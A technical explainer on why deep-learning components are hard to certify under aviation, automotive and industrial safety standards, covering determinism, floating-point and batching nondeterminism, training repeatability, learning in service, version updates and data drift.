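# Certification requirements that deep-learning components struggle to meet in safety-critical systems

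## How safety-critical software is certified, and where a neural network enters

In certification, an outside party gives written assurance that a product, process or service meets stated requirements. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) uses much the same definition and classes a system as safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people, wreck equipment or harm the environment. In aviation, the outside party is a public authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In other industries, it is often an independent assessor from a certification body. The developer produces the evidence (requirements documents, review records, test results), and the outside party decides whether it is good enough.

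Standards mostly determine what counts as good enough. For aircraft, industry associations write technical standards that carry no legal force, and the authorities then recognise them as an acceptable way to comply (Durand, Dubois and Moss, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, 2023). The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular that the FAA still lists as active, recognises the main software standard in this way. The circular is not mandatory, but a developer who chooses the standard must follow it in all applicable respects. Under the European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), a developer may propose another route if it gives an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it. A developer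 whose component cannot meet some clause of the standard therefore loses the usual route to approval and has to show that something else does the same job.

Machine-learning researchers use "certification" more narrowly. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) surveys methods for proving guarantees about a network's individual decisions, for instance that no sufficiently small change to the input would alter a decision. An authority may use such a proof as evidence, but the proof is not itself an approval. From here on, "certification" means the authority's approval.

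### The standards and their levels

DO-178C is the standard for software on aircraft. RTCA, an American association, published it in December 2011, and its European partner EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. It consists of objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows a developer has done so. ARP4754A, from the engineering society SAE International, sits one storey up. Engineers use it to break an aircraft down into systems and functions, and to work out with a companion document, ARP4761, how bad the failure of each function would be. (SAE revised it in 2023 as ARP4754B.)

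Outside aviation, the parent standard is IEC 61508, which applies internationally to electrical, electronic and programmable systems in industry generally. It covers functional safety, meaning protection from hazards that arise when such a system malfunctions. Several industries have adapted it, including the road vehicle industry, whose version is ISO 26262. According to *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), ISO 26262 covers development, production and maintenance, and its Part 6 is devoted to software.

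Each standard sets stricter requirements for software whose failure could do more harm. Aviation uses development assurance levels (DALs). A function is assigned Level A if its failure could be catastrophic, Level B if hazardous, Level C if major and Level D if minor. Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has no objectives. Severity also determines how often a function may fail. In the scale that Durand and colleagues reproduce, a catastrophic failure must occur less than once in 10⁹ flight hours and a hazardous one less than once in 10⁷, while a minor failure may occur about once in 10³.

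The level depends on what the component does, whatever technology it uses. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, examines an aircraft emergency braking system in which a network detects No Entry signs while the aircraft taxies, but considers only the warning to the crew. A lost or false warning is rated minor because the pilots are already watching for the signs and the system only backs them up. If the same network alone controlled the brakes, it might well need a stricter level.

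Cars have automotive safety integrity levels from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest. Engineers set the level by combining the severity of the possible harm with how often people are exposed to the situation and how well a driver could control it. Functions below ASIL A need only ordinary quality management. IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4, which rise with how much risk a safety function must remove.

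### Why the standards judge software by its development

Engineers can estimate how often physical parts such as brake pads and solder joints wear out or crack by testing enough of them. Software does not wear out, and its errors are design errors, caused by a wrong requirement or by code that departs from a correct one. These errors are present from the start, even if no one has yet encountered the input that exposes them. Because every copy of a program is identical, a program that mishandles an input in a given state will mishandle it again in every aircraft that carries it.

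Counting failures is a poor way to guard against such errors, at least where the targets are strict. Observing a rate of one failure in 10⁹ hours would require running the software for something like 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. The aviation guidelines for software therefore deliberately avoid failure probabilities, as Pai points out. Hardware is given numerical targets, while software is assigned a level that determines how much rigour its developers must put into finding and correcting errors.

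*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl et al., 2017) summarises the approach to certification in two steps: make sure that the specification is right, then make sure that the implementation satisfies it. *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Forsberg, Lindén et al., 2020) lists the usual means against design faults, including deterministic hardware and software and a development process driven by requirements. Engineers write some of those requirements without knowledge of the software's internals and derive others from its internal structure. The second kind needs a new approach when the software is a neural network. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch et al., 2016), a report for the FAA, states the underlying assumption that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before the system goes into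 operation.

The standards do not contain the argument for why a rigorous process should produce safe software. Two NASA researchers, Holloway and Graydon (2018), tried to reconstruct it for DO-178C in *Explicate '78*. At Level D, the least demanding level that has objectives, they found a conclusion that rests on two premises. The high-level software requirements must properly refine the system requirements, and the executable code must satisfy those high-level requirements. This establishes correctness, which amounts to safety only if a separate safety process has already supplied the right requirements. They found no reason in DO-178C or its supporting document why a given group of objectives should suffice for either premise, so they could only state that the objectives suffice.

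According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the committees that write standards presumably argue about safety when they decide what evidence to require, but they generally leave no record of the argument. When a neural network fails a clause that has no recorded reason, the applicant and the authority will both struggle to establish whether other evidence serves the same purpose.

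### What a network is

A neural network is a mathematical function: numbers go in and numbers come out. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function that is usually not a straight line:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant set, like the weights, during training, and φ is the activation function. A common choice of φ returns zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The small example given by Wilkinson and colleagues has three neurons in the input layer, two in a hidden layer and one in the output layer. A deep network has many hidden layers. Borg and colleagues were already describing networks with hundreds of millions of weights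 in 2018.

A training program sets those weights automatically. In supervised learning, developers collect examples that each pair an input with the desired output. The program runs the network on the examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating the process many times. The developers then test the network on examples they kept out of training. Running the trained network on an input, without changing the weights further, is called inference. As Tambon and colleagues explain, a conventional programmer writes the rules that govern behaviour, whereas training generates them from data.

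Once its weights are fixed, a neural network resembles any other program in that its errors are systematic, Pai observes: an input that once produced a wrong answer will always produce the same wrong answer. The probability of failure therefore depends only on how often such inputs occur. But developers of conventional software try to remove every error they find, while developers of a network expect some to remain and state its quality as a rate. Pai anticipates that aviation regulators will require numerical safety targets for components that contain networks, in addition to an assurance level, which would be a real change for software. A good rate would not be enough on its own. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers must also establish a model's limits and demonstrate that these create no unacceptable risk.

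### Where the component ends

The braking system has a lot of ordinary software around its network. Pre-processing code converts video from a camera into images of the type used in training. For each image, the network outputs whether it has detected a No Entry sign. Post-processing code confirms the sign if enough of twelve successive outputs are positive, in any order. A controller then sends the warning to the crew.

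Pai treats the pre-processing, the network and the post-processing as a single component. An earlier design of the same system had no pre-processing and put the confirmation step in the controller, so engineers choose where the component's boundary lies. Their choice affects what counts as a failure. A sign missed in one image is a failure of the component if the confirmation step is outside it, but need not be if the step is inside.

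Conventional assurance still applies to much of a system that contains a neural network. Forsberg and colleagues propose developing the pre-processing and post-processing under DO-178C and using a separate process, learning assurance, for the network itself. Learning assurance consists of planned activities on data, training and evaluation that give grounds to trust a trained model. Standards for it are in preparation. Even the program that performs inference can be ordinary code, mostly loops of multiplication and addition that one person can write and another can read.

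The file of weights is the unusual part of a neural network. DO-178C has a category, the parameter data item, for data that shape a program's behaviour without being code, and Holloway and Graydon list among the standard's objectives that such a file be correct and complete. A reviewer can check each entry in a table of engine limits against a document, but no document gives the correct value of each weight in a network.

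### The requirements in question

Engineers repeatedly cite six requirements when explaining why neural networks are hard to certify. The table gives the purpose of each requirement and where it appears. Clause numbers for ISO 26262 are from the first edition (2011).

| Requirement | Purpose | Where it appears | Explicit or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism: the same input and internal state always give the same output | Makes a test result a reliable guide to behaviour in service | Definition in DO-297, which guidance on multicore processors adopts; assumed by requirements-based testing in general | Mostly inferred |
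| Constant behaviour: the certified input-output function is the one that stays in service | Keeps the evidence true of the product in use | Rules for modified software in DO-178C, section 12.1, and in the FAA circular | Inferred from the rules on change |
| Coding standards: rules on how programmers write source code | Keep out error-prone constructions and keep code fit for review | DO-178C, 6.3.4.d; ISO 26262, Part 6 | Explicit |
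| Bounded complexity: limits on time, memory or the number of distinct behaviours | Lets engineers analyse the software in full and show that it meets its deadlines | Timing and memory: DO-178C, 6.3.4.f. Structural coverage: DO-178C, 6.4.4; ISO 26262, Part 6, 9.4.5. Low complexity as a topic for coding guidelines: ISO 26262, Part 6 | Explicit in pieces; a general limit on behaviours is inferred |
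| Traceability: documented links between requirements, design, code and tests, in both directions | Shows that the product meets every requirement and contains nothing unexplained | DO-178C, 6.3.1.f and 6.3.4.e; ISO 26262 | Explicit |
| Hazard and risk analysis: a systematic search for ways to cause harm, with their severity | Produces the safety requirements and sets the assurance level | ARP4754A with ARP4761; ISO 26262, Part 3; IEC 61508, Part 1 | Explicit, for the system as a whole |

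The distinction in the last column affects how an applicant can argue. An applicant must comply with an explicit clause or win approval for an alternative. When engineers have inferred a property, there may be no clause to breach, so it helps to ask which clauses would be impossible to satisfy without that property.

Traceability is the clearest of the explicit requirements. Durand and colleagues explain that under DO-178C, developers must trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the results of those tests. This also exposes code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. *Traceability and Deep Learning* (Borg, Englund and Durán, 2017) describes the same purpose for cars, where the manufacturer has to show that the delivered vehicle satisfies all the safety requirements. Hazard analysis is just as explicit a requirement, but for aircraft,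 DO-178C leaves it to the system's safety process. Coding standards apply to source code, so how much of a neural network they cover depends on whether its weights count as code.

Neidhoefer (2007), in *Determinism and autonomy in the National Airspace System*, wrote that neither the literature nor the major committees had addressed determinism as a characteristic of autonomous systems. Wilkinson and colleagues define a deterministic system as one whose future states involve no randomness, but drop the word for the rest of their report because they find it too complex to be useful. Rapita Systems, a supplier of verification tools, refers to a DO-178C definition that multicore processors cannot meet. It says the guidance for such processors instead borrows from DO-297 and defines determinism as a predictable, repeatable outcome within a specific period of time. These definitions are not quite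 the same, since a program could repeat its outputs perfectly and still miss its deadline.

Engineers insist on determinism because so much of their evidence comes from pass/fail tests. In describing its SAFEXPLAIN project, the Barcelona supercomputing centre BSC says that the "stochastic nature" of deep-learning software conflicts with the need for deterministic software that engineers can verify by such tests. However, Pai holds that a trained network that no longer learns is deterministic, as do Forsberg and colleagues.

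The requirement that software have bounded complexity is partly written in DO-178C and partly inferred by engineers. The standard requires developers to examine running time and memory use, and to measure how much of the program's structure their tests have exercised. Level A uses a strict measure called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can independently affect the outcome. DO-178C sets no limit on how many distinct behaviours a program may have, but engineers infer one because someone has to complete the analysis.

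Rules about change keep the behaviour of approved software constant. Under the FAA circular, a developer who modifies approved software must analyse the impact of the change and repeat verification where the analysis shows it is needed. If operators can load new software in the field, they must be able to verify its part number, and the equipment must be protected against accidental loading during flight. These rules depend on people changing software in separate steps, with time to check each one. They do not expressly ban a program that rewrites its own weights in flight, but such a program would leave the developer no time to check the changes. Durand and colleagues exclude learning in service from their certification scheme because inference would run on a model that nobody had verified.

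## Determinism: the same output for the same input

The working group drafting ED-324, a European aviation standard for machine learning, describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. The phrase appears undefined in the group's aims on EUROCAE's page *WG-114*. As mentioned earlier, Pai and Forsberg et al. hold that a frozen network, one that no longer learns, is deterministic. If the working group were literally right, the pass/fail tests on which certification relies would prove little.

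People use the word for at least four properties, and much of the disagreement comes from mixing them up:

- Determinism of inference: a trained network, run twice on the same input from the same internal state, gives the same output both times.
- Repeatability of training: two training runs with the same data, settings and program end with the same weights.
- Random sampling: the software draws its final output by lot, using probabilities that the network has calculated.
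- Predictability: an engineer can say in advance what the network will do with an input that nobody has tried.

A sign detector on an aircraft can easily have one of these properties and lack another. It may give exactly the same output each time it receives the same image, even though a second training run would have produced different weights and nobody could have predicted how it would respond to a sign half covered in snow.

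Random sampling is the easiest source of nondeterminism to deal with. A large language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and the surrounding program draws one at random. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token instead. A sign detector can avoid sampling by comparing a score with a threshold. When a program does sample, its "random" numbers usually come from a formula that starts from a stored number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. The seed is then part of the internal state, so the component still meets the definition of determinism.

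Some safety features reintroduce randomness. Forsberg and colleagues discuss Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates the uncertainty in a network's output by running the network several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. A developer who used it in service would have to control the random seed as well as the weights to get the same result for the same input.

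### Rounding makes the order of a sum matter

On paper, a frozen network is a fixed function, and that would settle the matter for inference. But computers round. Single precision, a 32-bit number format in wide use for networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, which is 16777216, but from there to 2²⁵ it can hold only the even ones. The result of adding two 1s to 16777216 therefore depends on the order:

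(16777216 + 1) + 1 = 16777216

16777216 + (1 + 1) = 16777218

In the upper sum, 16777217 lies halfway between two numbers that the format can represent, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 16777216. The other 1 is lost the same way. In the lower sum, the two 1s are added first to make 2, and the total, 16777218, can be represented exactly. Extra digits make the error smaller but do not remove it. Szasz (2025), which examines how rounding can invalidate a mathematical proof about a network, gives the same example for double precision, where the loss begins at 2⁵³.

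A single neuron may add up thousands of products of very different sizes. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero and added them in 10,000 shuffled orders. This produced 102 different results, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

Parallel hardware can change the order of the additions, and therefore the result. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for large networks, has many cores, and its software divides the work among them to keep them busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, and two cores. If this row is the only work, one core computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the processor adds the two results. If three more rows arrive at the same time, there is enough work to give each core whole rows, so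 a single core adds a, b, c and d from left to right. If the four numbers are 16777216, 0, 1 and 1, the sum is 16777218 when the row is processed alone and 16777216 when it is processed with the other three.

### The same network on 75 machines

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, ran trained image classifiers on 75 combinations of processor type, core count and memory size. They kept the model, the input and the version of TensorFlow (a machine-learning framework) fixed, and compared the final scores digit by digit. The 75 platforms produced up to 26 different sets of scores for the same model and input.

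The researchers call inference deterministic if one platform always returns the same output for the same input, and consistent if every platform returns that same output. On the 64 platforms that used only an ordinary processor (CPU), they found inference deterministic but not consistent. Together, the machines produced between 3 and 16 different outputs, depending on the model. The differences were explained by how many numbers one instruction can handle at once and how many cores share the work, since both affect how the processor splits a long sum.

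The 11 GPU platforms were less consistent. No two GPUs produced identical outputs, and 39 of the 99 outputs that the researchers examined varied even on the same GPU. They traced this to how the software chooses algorithms for convolution, a weighted sum that slides across the picture. Image networks rely on convolution, and several algorithms can compute it that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but round differently. Before the first inference of a session, the software times the available algorithms for each layer and keeps the fastest. It times each one only once, so even slight activity elsewhere in the computer can change which one it keeps. In 33 sessions on one Nvidia P100, the researchers saw six different sequences of algorithms and four different outputs.

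A developer can prevent much of this. When Schlögl and colleagues controlled for the causes they had found, all outputs became deterministic and consistent. TensorFlow has an option to use the first suitable algorithm instead of the fastest. Different GPUs may still produce different outputs under that option, because they support different algorithms, but an aircraft maker who certifies one model of GPU may be able to accept that. A developer can also convert the network to whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition makes no difference as long as no total grows too large for the format. According to earlier work that Schlögl and colleagues cite, this removes all deviations, but they caution that reducing precision does not help when the GPU software switches algorithms.

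These differences rarely change the network's decision. In an example from slides by Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors labelled a picture "shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor did so with 0.98742346. The researchers then searched near the boundary between two labels and found an input that the Intel machines labelled "shirt", at 0.50000011, and the AMD machine labelled "coat", at 0.49999996. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reports similar "Chimera examples" for different mathematical libraries. These inputs can consist entirely of whole numbers, like the pixels of an ordinary image file, so an attacker could submit them as normal pictures.

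*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of search to medical models. It compared a reference version on one GPU with versions spread over two or four, looking for small changes to an image that left the reference version's output right and made the other version's wrong. In one test, the reference version correctly identified an abdominal CT scan, but a two-GPU version labelled it a chest X-ray. The search succeeded for 21 to 43% of inputs with the simpler models and for 32 to 98% with models that handle both images and text. These rates show how easy it is to make such images deliberately, but not how often a hospital would encounter one by accident.

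In these experiments, the reference version resembles the computer on which a developer trains and evaluates a network, and the other version resembles the computer in the product. *Scalpel* (2025) finds inconsistent outputs in automotive deep-learning software too, and traces them to mismatched implementations, lost precision and randomness. A developer who wants to rely on test results therefore needs to obtain or at least confirm them on the hardware and software that will be in service.

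### Batching, and the price of removing its effect

Much of the newer evidence comes from large language models. A server groups requests from many users into a batch and processes them together, like the four rows of numbers above. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. From the 103rd token, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a tiny numerical difference that changes one token can change the rest of the text.

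Thinking Machines Lab traced the differences in a language model's output for the same input to the number of other requests on the server. This number changed the size of the batch, and the batch size changed the order in which the GPU added numbers. A common explanation had been that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. Some GPU operations do add numbers in the order in which the cores deliver them, but the company points out that a language model normally uses none of these during inference. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. The company then wrote batch-invariant kernels (small programs that run on the GPU), which add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 generated texts were identical.

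This made the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Other developers later cut the overhead from about 62% to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), which calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem". The slowdown can be greater under heavier workloads. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which a single request that needed determinism reduced the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, and Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

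Much of that slowdown comes from supporting batches of varying size. Zhao, Yang and colleagues noticed that most standard kernels already give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system, CoRun, processes each incoming prompt by itself, then generates answers in batches of a fixed size, filling empty places with dummy data. In one comparison, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. On each of three models, all 32 test prompts gave identical results whether run alone or with other prompts. *BlockLock* (2026) also uses standard kernels at a fixed batch size, and *Vosti* (2026) goes further by formally proving that a given request always gets the same output, under stated assumptions.

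CoRun's guarantee holds only for the same hardware, software and number format. This would inconvenience a company that rents out computing time, but the maker of a certified product has to control all three anyway. Batching, a serious source of variation on a shared server, is a minor one in a braking system because there are no other users. A sign detector receives images from a known number of cameras at a known rate, so its developer can fix the batch size at the design stage and avoid the overhead of supporting other sizes.

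Higher precision also reduces variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) proposes storing weights in 16 bits to save memory but doing all the arithmetic in 32. A developer who needs exact repetition still has to fix the order of the additions, because that order can also change a 32-bit result, as the example with 16777216 shows.

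### Training the same network twice

Training varies far more than inference. The best-known measurements are from the 2020 paper *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, for which Pham, Qian and colleagues trained image networks 16 times each with the same data and settings. The accuracy of one small network, LeNet5, ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%. Some of those runs had plainly failed, but even with failures excluded, the best and worst runs of a similar network differed by 10.8 percentage points.

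Much of this variation comes from randomness that developers add deliberately. They start from random weights, shuffle the examples and switch off random neurons during training because this tends to produce better networks. Fixing the seeds makes these random choices repeatable. Pham and colleagues fixed them for a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, and also kept the software and the GPU the same. Accuracy still varied between 77.3% and 80.2%, now only because of how the software carried out the calculations. For pictures of camels, it varied between 38.1% and 90.5%. In their survey of 901 researchers and practitioners, 83.8% did not know of such variation or were unsure about it.

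Differences in the last digit can grow large during training because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Summers and Dinneen, in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), found that variation inside a low-level library can matter as much as completely different starting weights. According to *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), they also found that changing one weight by the smallest amount the number format allows substantially changed performance.

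Training can be made repeatable, but this makes it slower. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 training runs of a small network produced 1,000 different sets of weights. Training took 0.48 seconds with deterministic operations and 0.18 seconds without. The surest remedy Pham and colleagues mention is to run everything in sequence on a single processor thread, which would take months or years for many models.

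The aircraft carries one file of weights, and engineers test that file. It is no less deterministic because another training run would have produced a different one, just as a routine is no less reliable because its programmer would write it differently a second time. But the camel figures show that test evidence for one file may not hold for another. Two networks can come out of the same process with nearly the same overall accuracy and differ widely on one kind of object. If that object were a No Entry sign instead of a camel, an engineer would want to test the second network from scratch, and the same applies to any retrained update.

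### Deterministic and still surprising

A sign detector can pass every test of determinism and still behave in a way that would worry anyone who had to rely on it. Suppose the detector runs on fixed hardware and software, repeats its scores to the last digit, and reports a sign whenever the score is above 0.5. One image scores 0.5000001. Making a single pixel very slightly darker lowers the score to 0.4999999. However many times the engineers run the two images, the detector reports a sign in the original and none in the altered copy.

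Real networks can be much more fragile than this. Forsberg and colleagues note that changes people can hardly see can make a deep network fail completely. An attacker can search for such changes. Snow, fog and an ageing sensor also alter the image, although these changes are not chosen to produce the worst case.

Conventional software can also change its output abruptly. A program that warns the crew below 1,000 feet will be silent at 1,000 feet and sound an alarm at 999. But an engineer chose that threshold, wrote it in a requirement and can test on either side of it. A network's boundary between "sign" and "no sign" comes from training, and no document lists the images that lie along it. There are also too many possible images for anyone to check them all. Forsberg and colleagues consider images of 512 by 512 pixels with 2²⁴ possible colours per pixel, and the number of such images has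 about 1.9 million digits.

A deterministic component can seem random to an observer who cannot see all of its input. As an aircraft taxies towards a sign, the detector may find the sign in two images, miss it in the third and find it again in the fourth, though a pilot could not tell the four images apart. The detector would give the same answer if it received exactly the same image again, but a camera almost never records the same picture twice, because the light shifts and the sensor adds noise. Users of the language-model server were in a similar position. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the server was deterministic if all the requests on it are counted as its input, but each user saw only their own request.

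### The sense that certification needs

Pass/fail testing depends on deterministic inference, which a frozen network can provide. The developer has to fix the processor, libraries, algorithms, batch size and any seeds, then confirm on the actual hardware that the outputs repeat. This takes work and may slow inference, but none of the variation in the measurements above was found to come from the network itself. Agreement across different machines matters only if the developer wants to use results from one machine as evidence about another. The working group's phrase is therefore wrong about frozen networks if it refers to inference.

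Critics who call deep networks non-deterministic have a point if they mean that the networks are unpredictable. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) uses the more careful term "apparent non-determinism", which it attributes to the difficulty of understanding how networks work inside and the lack of explicit requirements leading to the code. Certification requires predictability as well as determinism, and determinism doesn't guarantee it. Engineers can predict what conventional software will do largely because they specified its behavior and can read the code.

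For a network, they can fall back on a statistical description, and Zhao, Banks and colleagues show how a fixed function can have a probability of failure:

G = Σ 1[f(x) ≠ g(x)] · P(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. f(x) is the network's answer, g(x) is the right answer, and the bracketed term is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. P(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation. The formula expresses Pai's point about systematic errors, since f is fixed and chance enters only through P. G equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. A network with a G of 10⁻⁴ would give a wrong answer about once in 10,000 demands.

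## Constant behaviour: frozen networks, learning in service and updates

Constant behaviour requires the certified input-output function to stay in service. A network that keeps learning can fail this requirement even if it is deterministic, because its weights are part of its internal state and can move away from those in the certified file.

Suppose a warning device multiplies a sensor reading by a weight w and sounds an alarm when the product exceeds 10. At release, w is 1. Each time the operator cancels an alarm as false, the device lowers w by 1%. This process is deterministic, so an engineer who knows the history can work out w by hand. After ten cancellations, w is about 0.904. A reading of 11 set off the alarm at release but no longer does, because 0.904 × 11 is about 9.9. A second copy of the device, whose operator has never cancelled an alarm, still sounds at 11, so the two devices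 now compute different functions, only one of which the maker certified.

Certifying a network's weights together with the rule for changing them would satisfy the definition of constant behaviour, since that combination never changes, but it would add no evidence about the states the network could reach by learning. Certified software often has memory, but engineers can sometimes test every state it can hold. The confirmation step in the aircraft braking system described earlier stores the last twelve outputs of its network. These yes-or-no outputs can form only 4,096 combinations, so engineers can test them all. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible states, and engineers test only one of them before release.

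### Learning in service

A test campaign produces evidence about the function f(x; w₀), where w₀ denotes the network's weights at release. A network that keeps learning in service computes f(x; wₜ) instead after time t. The measured error rate, the known failures and any mathematical proofs all apply to f(x; w₀). After a small change in the weights, most outputs may well be the same, but engineers cannot tell which ones differ without testing again.

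Another problem is that nobody has reviewed the examples the network learns from in service. Long periods of uneventful operation produce thousands of similar examples, and a network that trains only on those can get worse at rare situations it used to handle.

In the 2000s, NASA tested a controller that learned in flight on a modified F-15. Damage changes how an aircraft flies, so a controller tuned for the intact aircraft no longer matches it, and engineers hoped that one that adapts would keep the aircraft flyable. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes experiments in which a neural network adjusted the control commands while the aircraft flew with a simulated stuck stabilator, a moving surface at the tail. Pilots flew in formation with the adaptation on and off. With it on, the aircraft's pitch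 response generally improved, but the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other.

The engineers had chosen this failure in advance, and test pilots were flying the aircraft. A certification authority would also want evidence about unplanned failures. Still, the improvement in pitch shows that a ban on learning has a drawback. The evidence for a fixed controller depends on the aircraft being intact, so it also stops being valid when the tail is damaged.

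A developer could limit how far the weights may move and then prove a safety property for every permitted setting. That would restore the evidence, but the proof is much harder than for a single file of weights. Regulators have mostly treated frozen networks and those that learn in service separately. According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), the FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned AI", trained before deployment, from "learning AI", which adapts in operation and needs additional oversight through runtime monitoring and continued safety evaluation. The draft aviation standard does not cover learning in service.

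### Two versions with the same score

Most developers avoid the problem by retraining a network on their own premises and releasing the result as a new version. Each version stays constant in service, and engineers have time to examine it before release.

When conventional software changes, developers can often limit what they re-examine. The structure of the code shows which functions a changed line can affect, so they repeat only the tests for those functions. Retraining a neural network can change every weight, and every weight may affect every output, so analysing the change cannot rule out a difference in any output.

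An update can introduce new errors without changing a network's average accuracy. Suppose engineers test an old and a new version of a sign detector on the same 10,000 images, and each gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 1%. If both fail on the same 100 images, the update has introduced no new errors. If their errors are statistically independent, they should share about one error (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01), leaving about 99 regressions, which are images that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Real versions usually fall between these two cases because some images are hard for any network.

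Say the versions share 60 errors. The new version then corrects 40 old errors and adds 40 new ones. Suppose also that 200 of the images show signs in snow, and that all the new errors are among them:

| | Snow (200 images) | Other conditions (9,800 images) | All 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2 errors (1%) | 98 errors (1%) | 100 errors (1%) |
| New version | 42 errors (21%) | 58 errors (0.6%) | 100 errors (1%) |

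An engineer who looks only at the last column will conclude that the update made no difference, but it does make a difference to a pilot flying in a northern winter.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain how this can happen in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training selects a network that does well on examples like those in the training data, but many different networks do equally well on them, and details such as the random seed determine which one the developer gets. These networks can disagree on inputs that are rare or absent in the training data. The researchers trained image classifiers that differed only in the seed, and found that accuracy was almost the same on the standard test but varied much more on artificially degraded pictures. They found a similar pattern in networks that diagnose eye disease, when the photographs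 came from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The results for camel pictures in the earlier training experiments are consistent with this explanation.

Developers can look for regressions by comparing the old and new versions' outputs image by image. They can also keep a list of cases that every new version must get right. Even if the new version makes no new errors on 10,000 images drawn at random from operation, engineers can say with 95% confidence only that it makes fewer than about 3 new errors per 10,000. If they use the same test to choose among many candidate versions, the chosen version's score may be partly due to luck with those images.

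### A constant function in a changing world

Freezing the weights prevents regressions until the developer releases an update, but the error rate can still change. In the earlier formula for the failure probability G, freezing keeps the network's answers f constant, while the input probabilities P and the right answers g depend on the world.

Take the new version of the sign detector and leave it exactly as it is. In the test set, 2% of the images showed snow, and the error rate was 1%. If an airline now flies it on routes where 20% of the images show snow, the expected error rate is

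0.20 × 21% + 0.80 × 0.59% ≈ 4.7%

The rate has more than quadrupled although no weights have changed. The old version would have stayed at 1%, because it is as accurate in snow as elsewhere.

Data drift is a change in P. A new camera, a dirty lens or a different season can cause it. Beckers (2025), in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, lists image faults, changes in brightness and contrast, and dirt among the conditions that an AI system guarding a machine must withstand. Concept drift is a change in g, the right answer. If an airport authority changed a marking's meaning from forbidding entry to permitting it, the detector would misclassify images it used to classify correctly.

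Conventional software can also fail when it stays the same while the system around it changes. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost less than a minute after launch because guidance software reused from Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal velocity. An engineer who asked the right question could have found that limit in the code, because it came from the size of the number a variable could hold, but a neural network has no such written limit to find.

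Developers therefore define an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which a component is meant to work. Any claim about the component's safety holds only within that domain. This helps when aircraft with the detector start flying in conditions that the domain excludes, but not in the snow example if the domain already included snow, since only the share of snowy images changed.

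*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* also describes drift monitoring, the continuous comparison of a network's inputs and outputs in service with those seen in training. It adds that practical guidance for the operational phase remains vague or depends on developers and operators. A more basic difficulty is that no one supplies the right answer for each image in service, so a monitor can show that the inputs have changed but usually not whether the network is making more errors.

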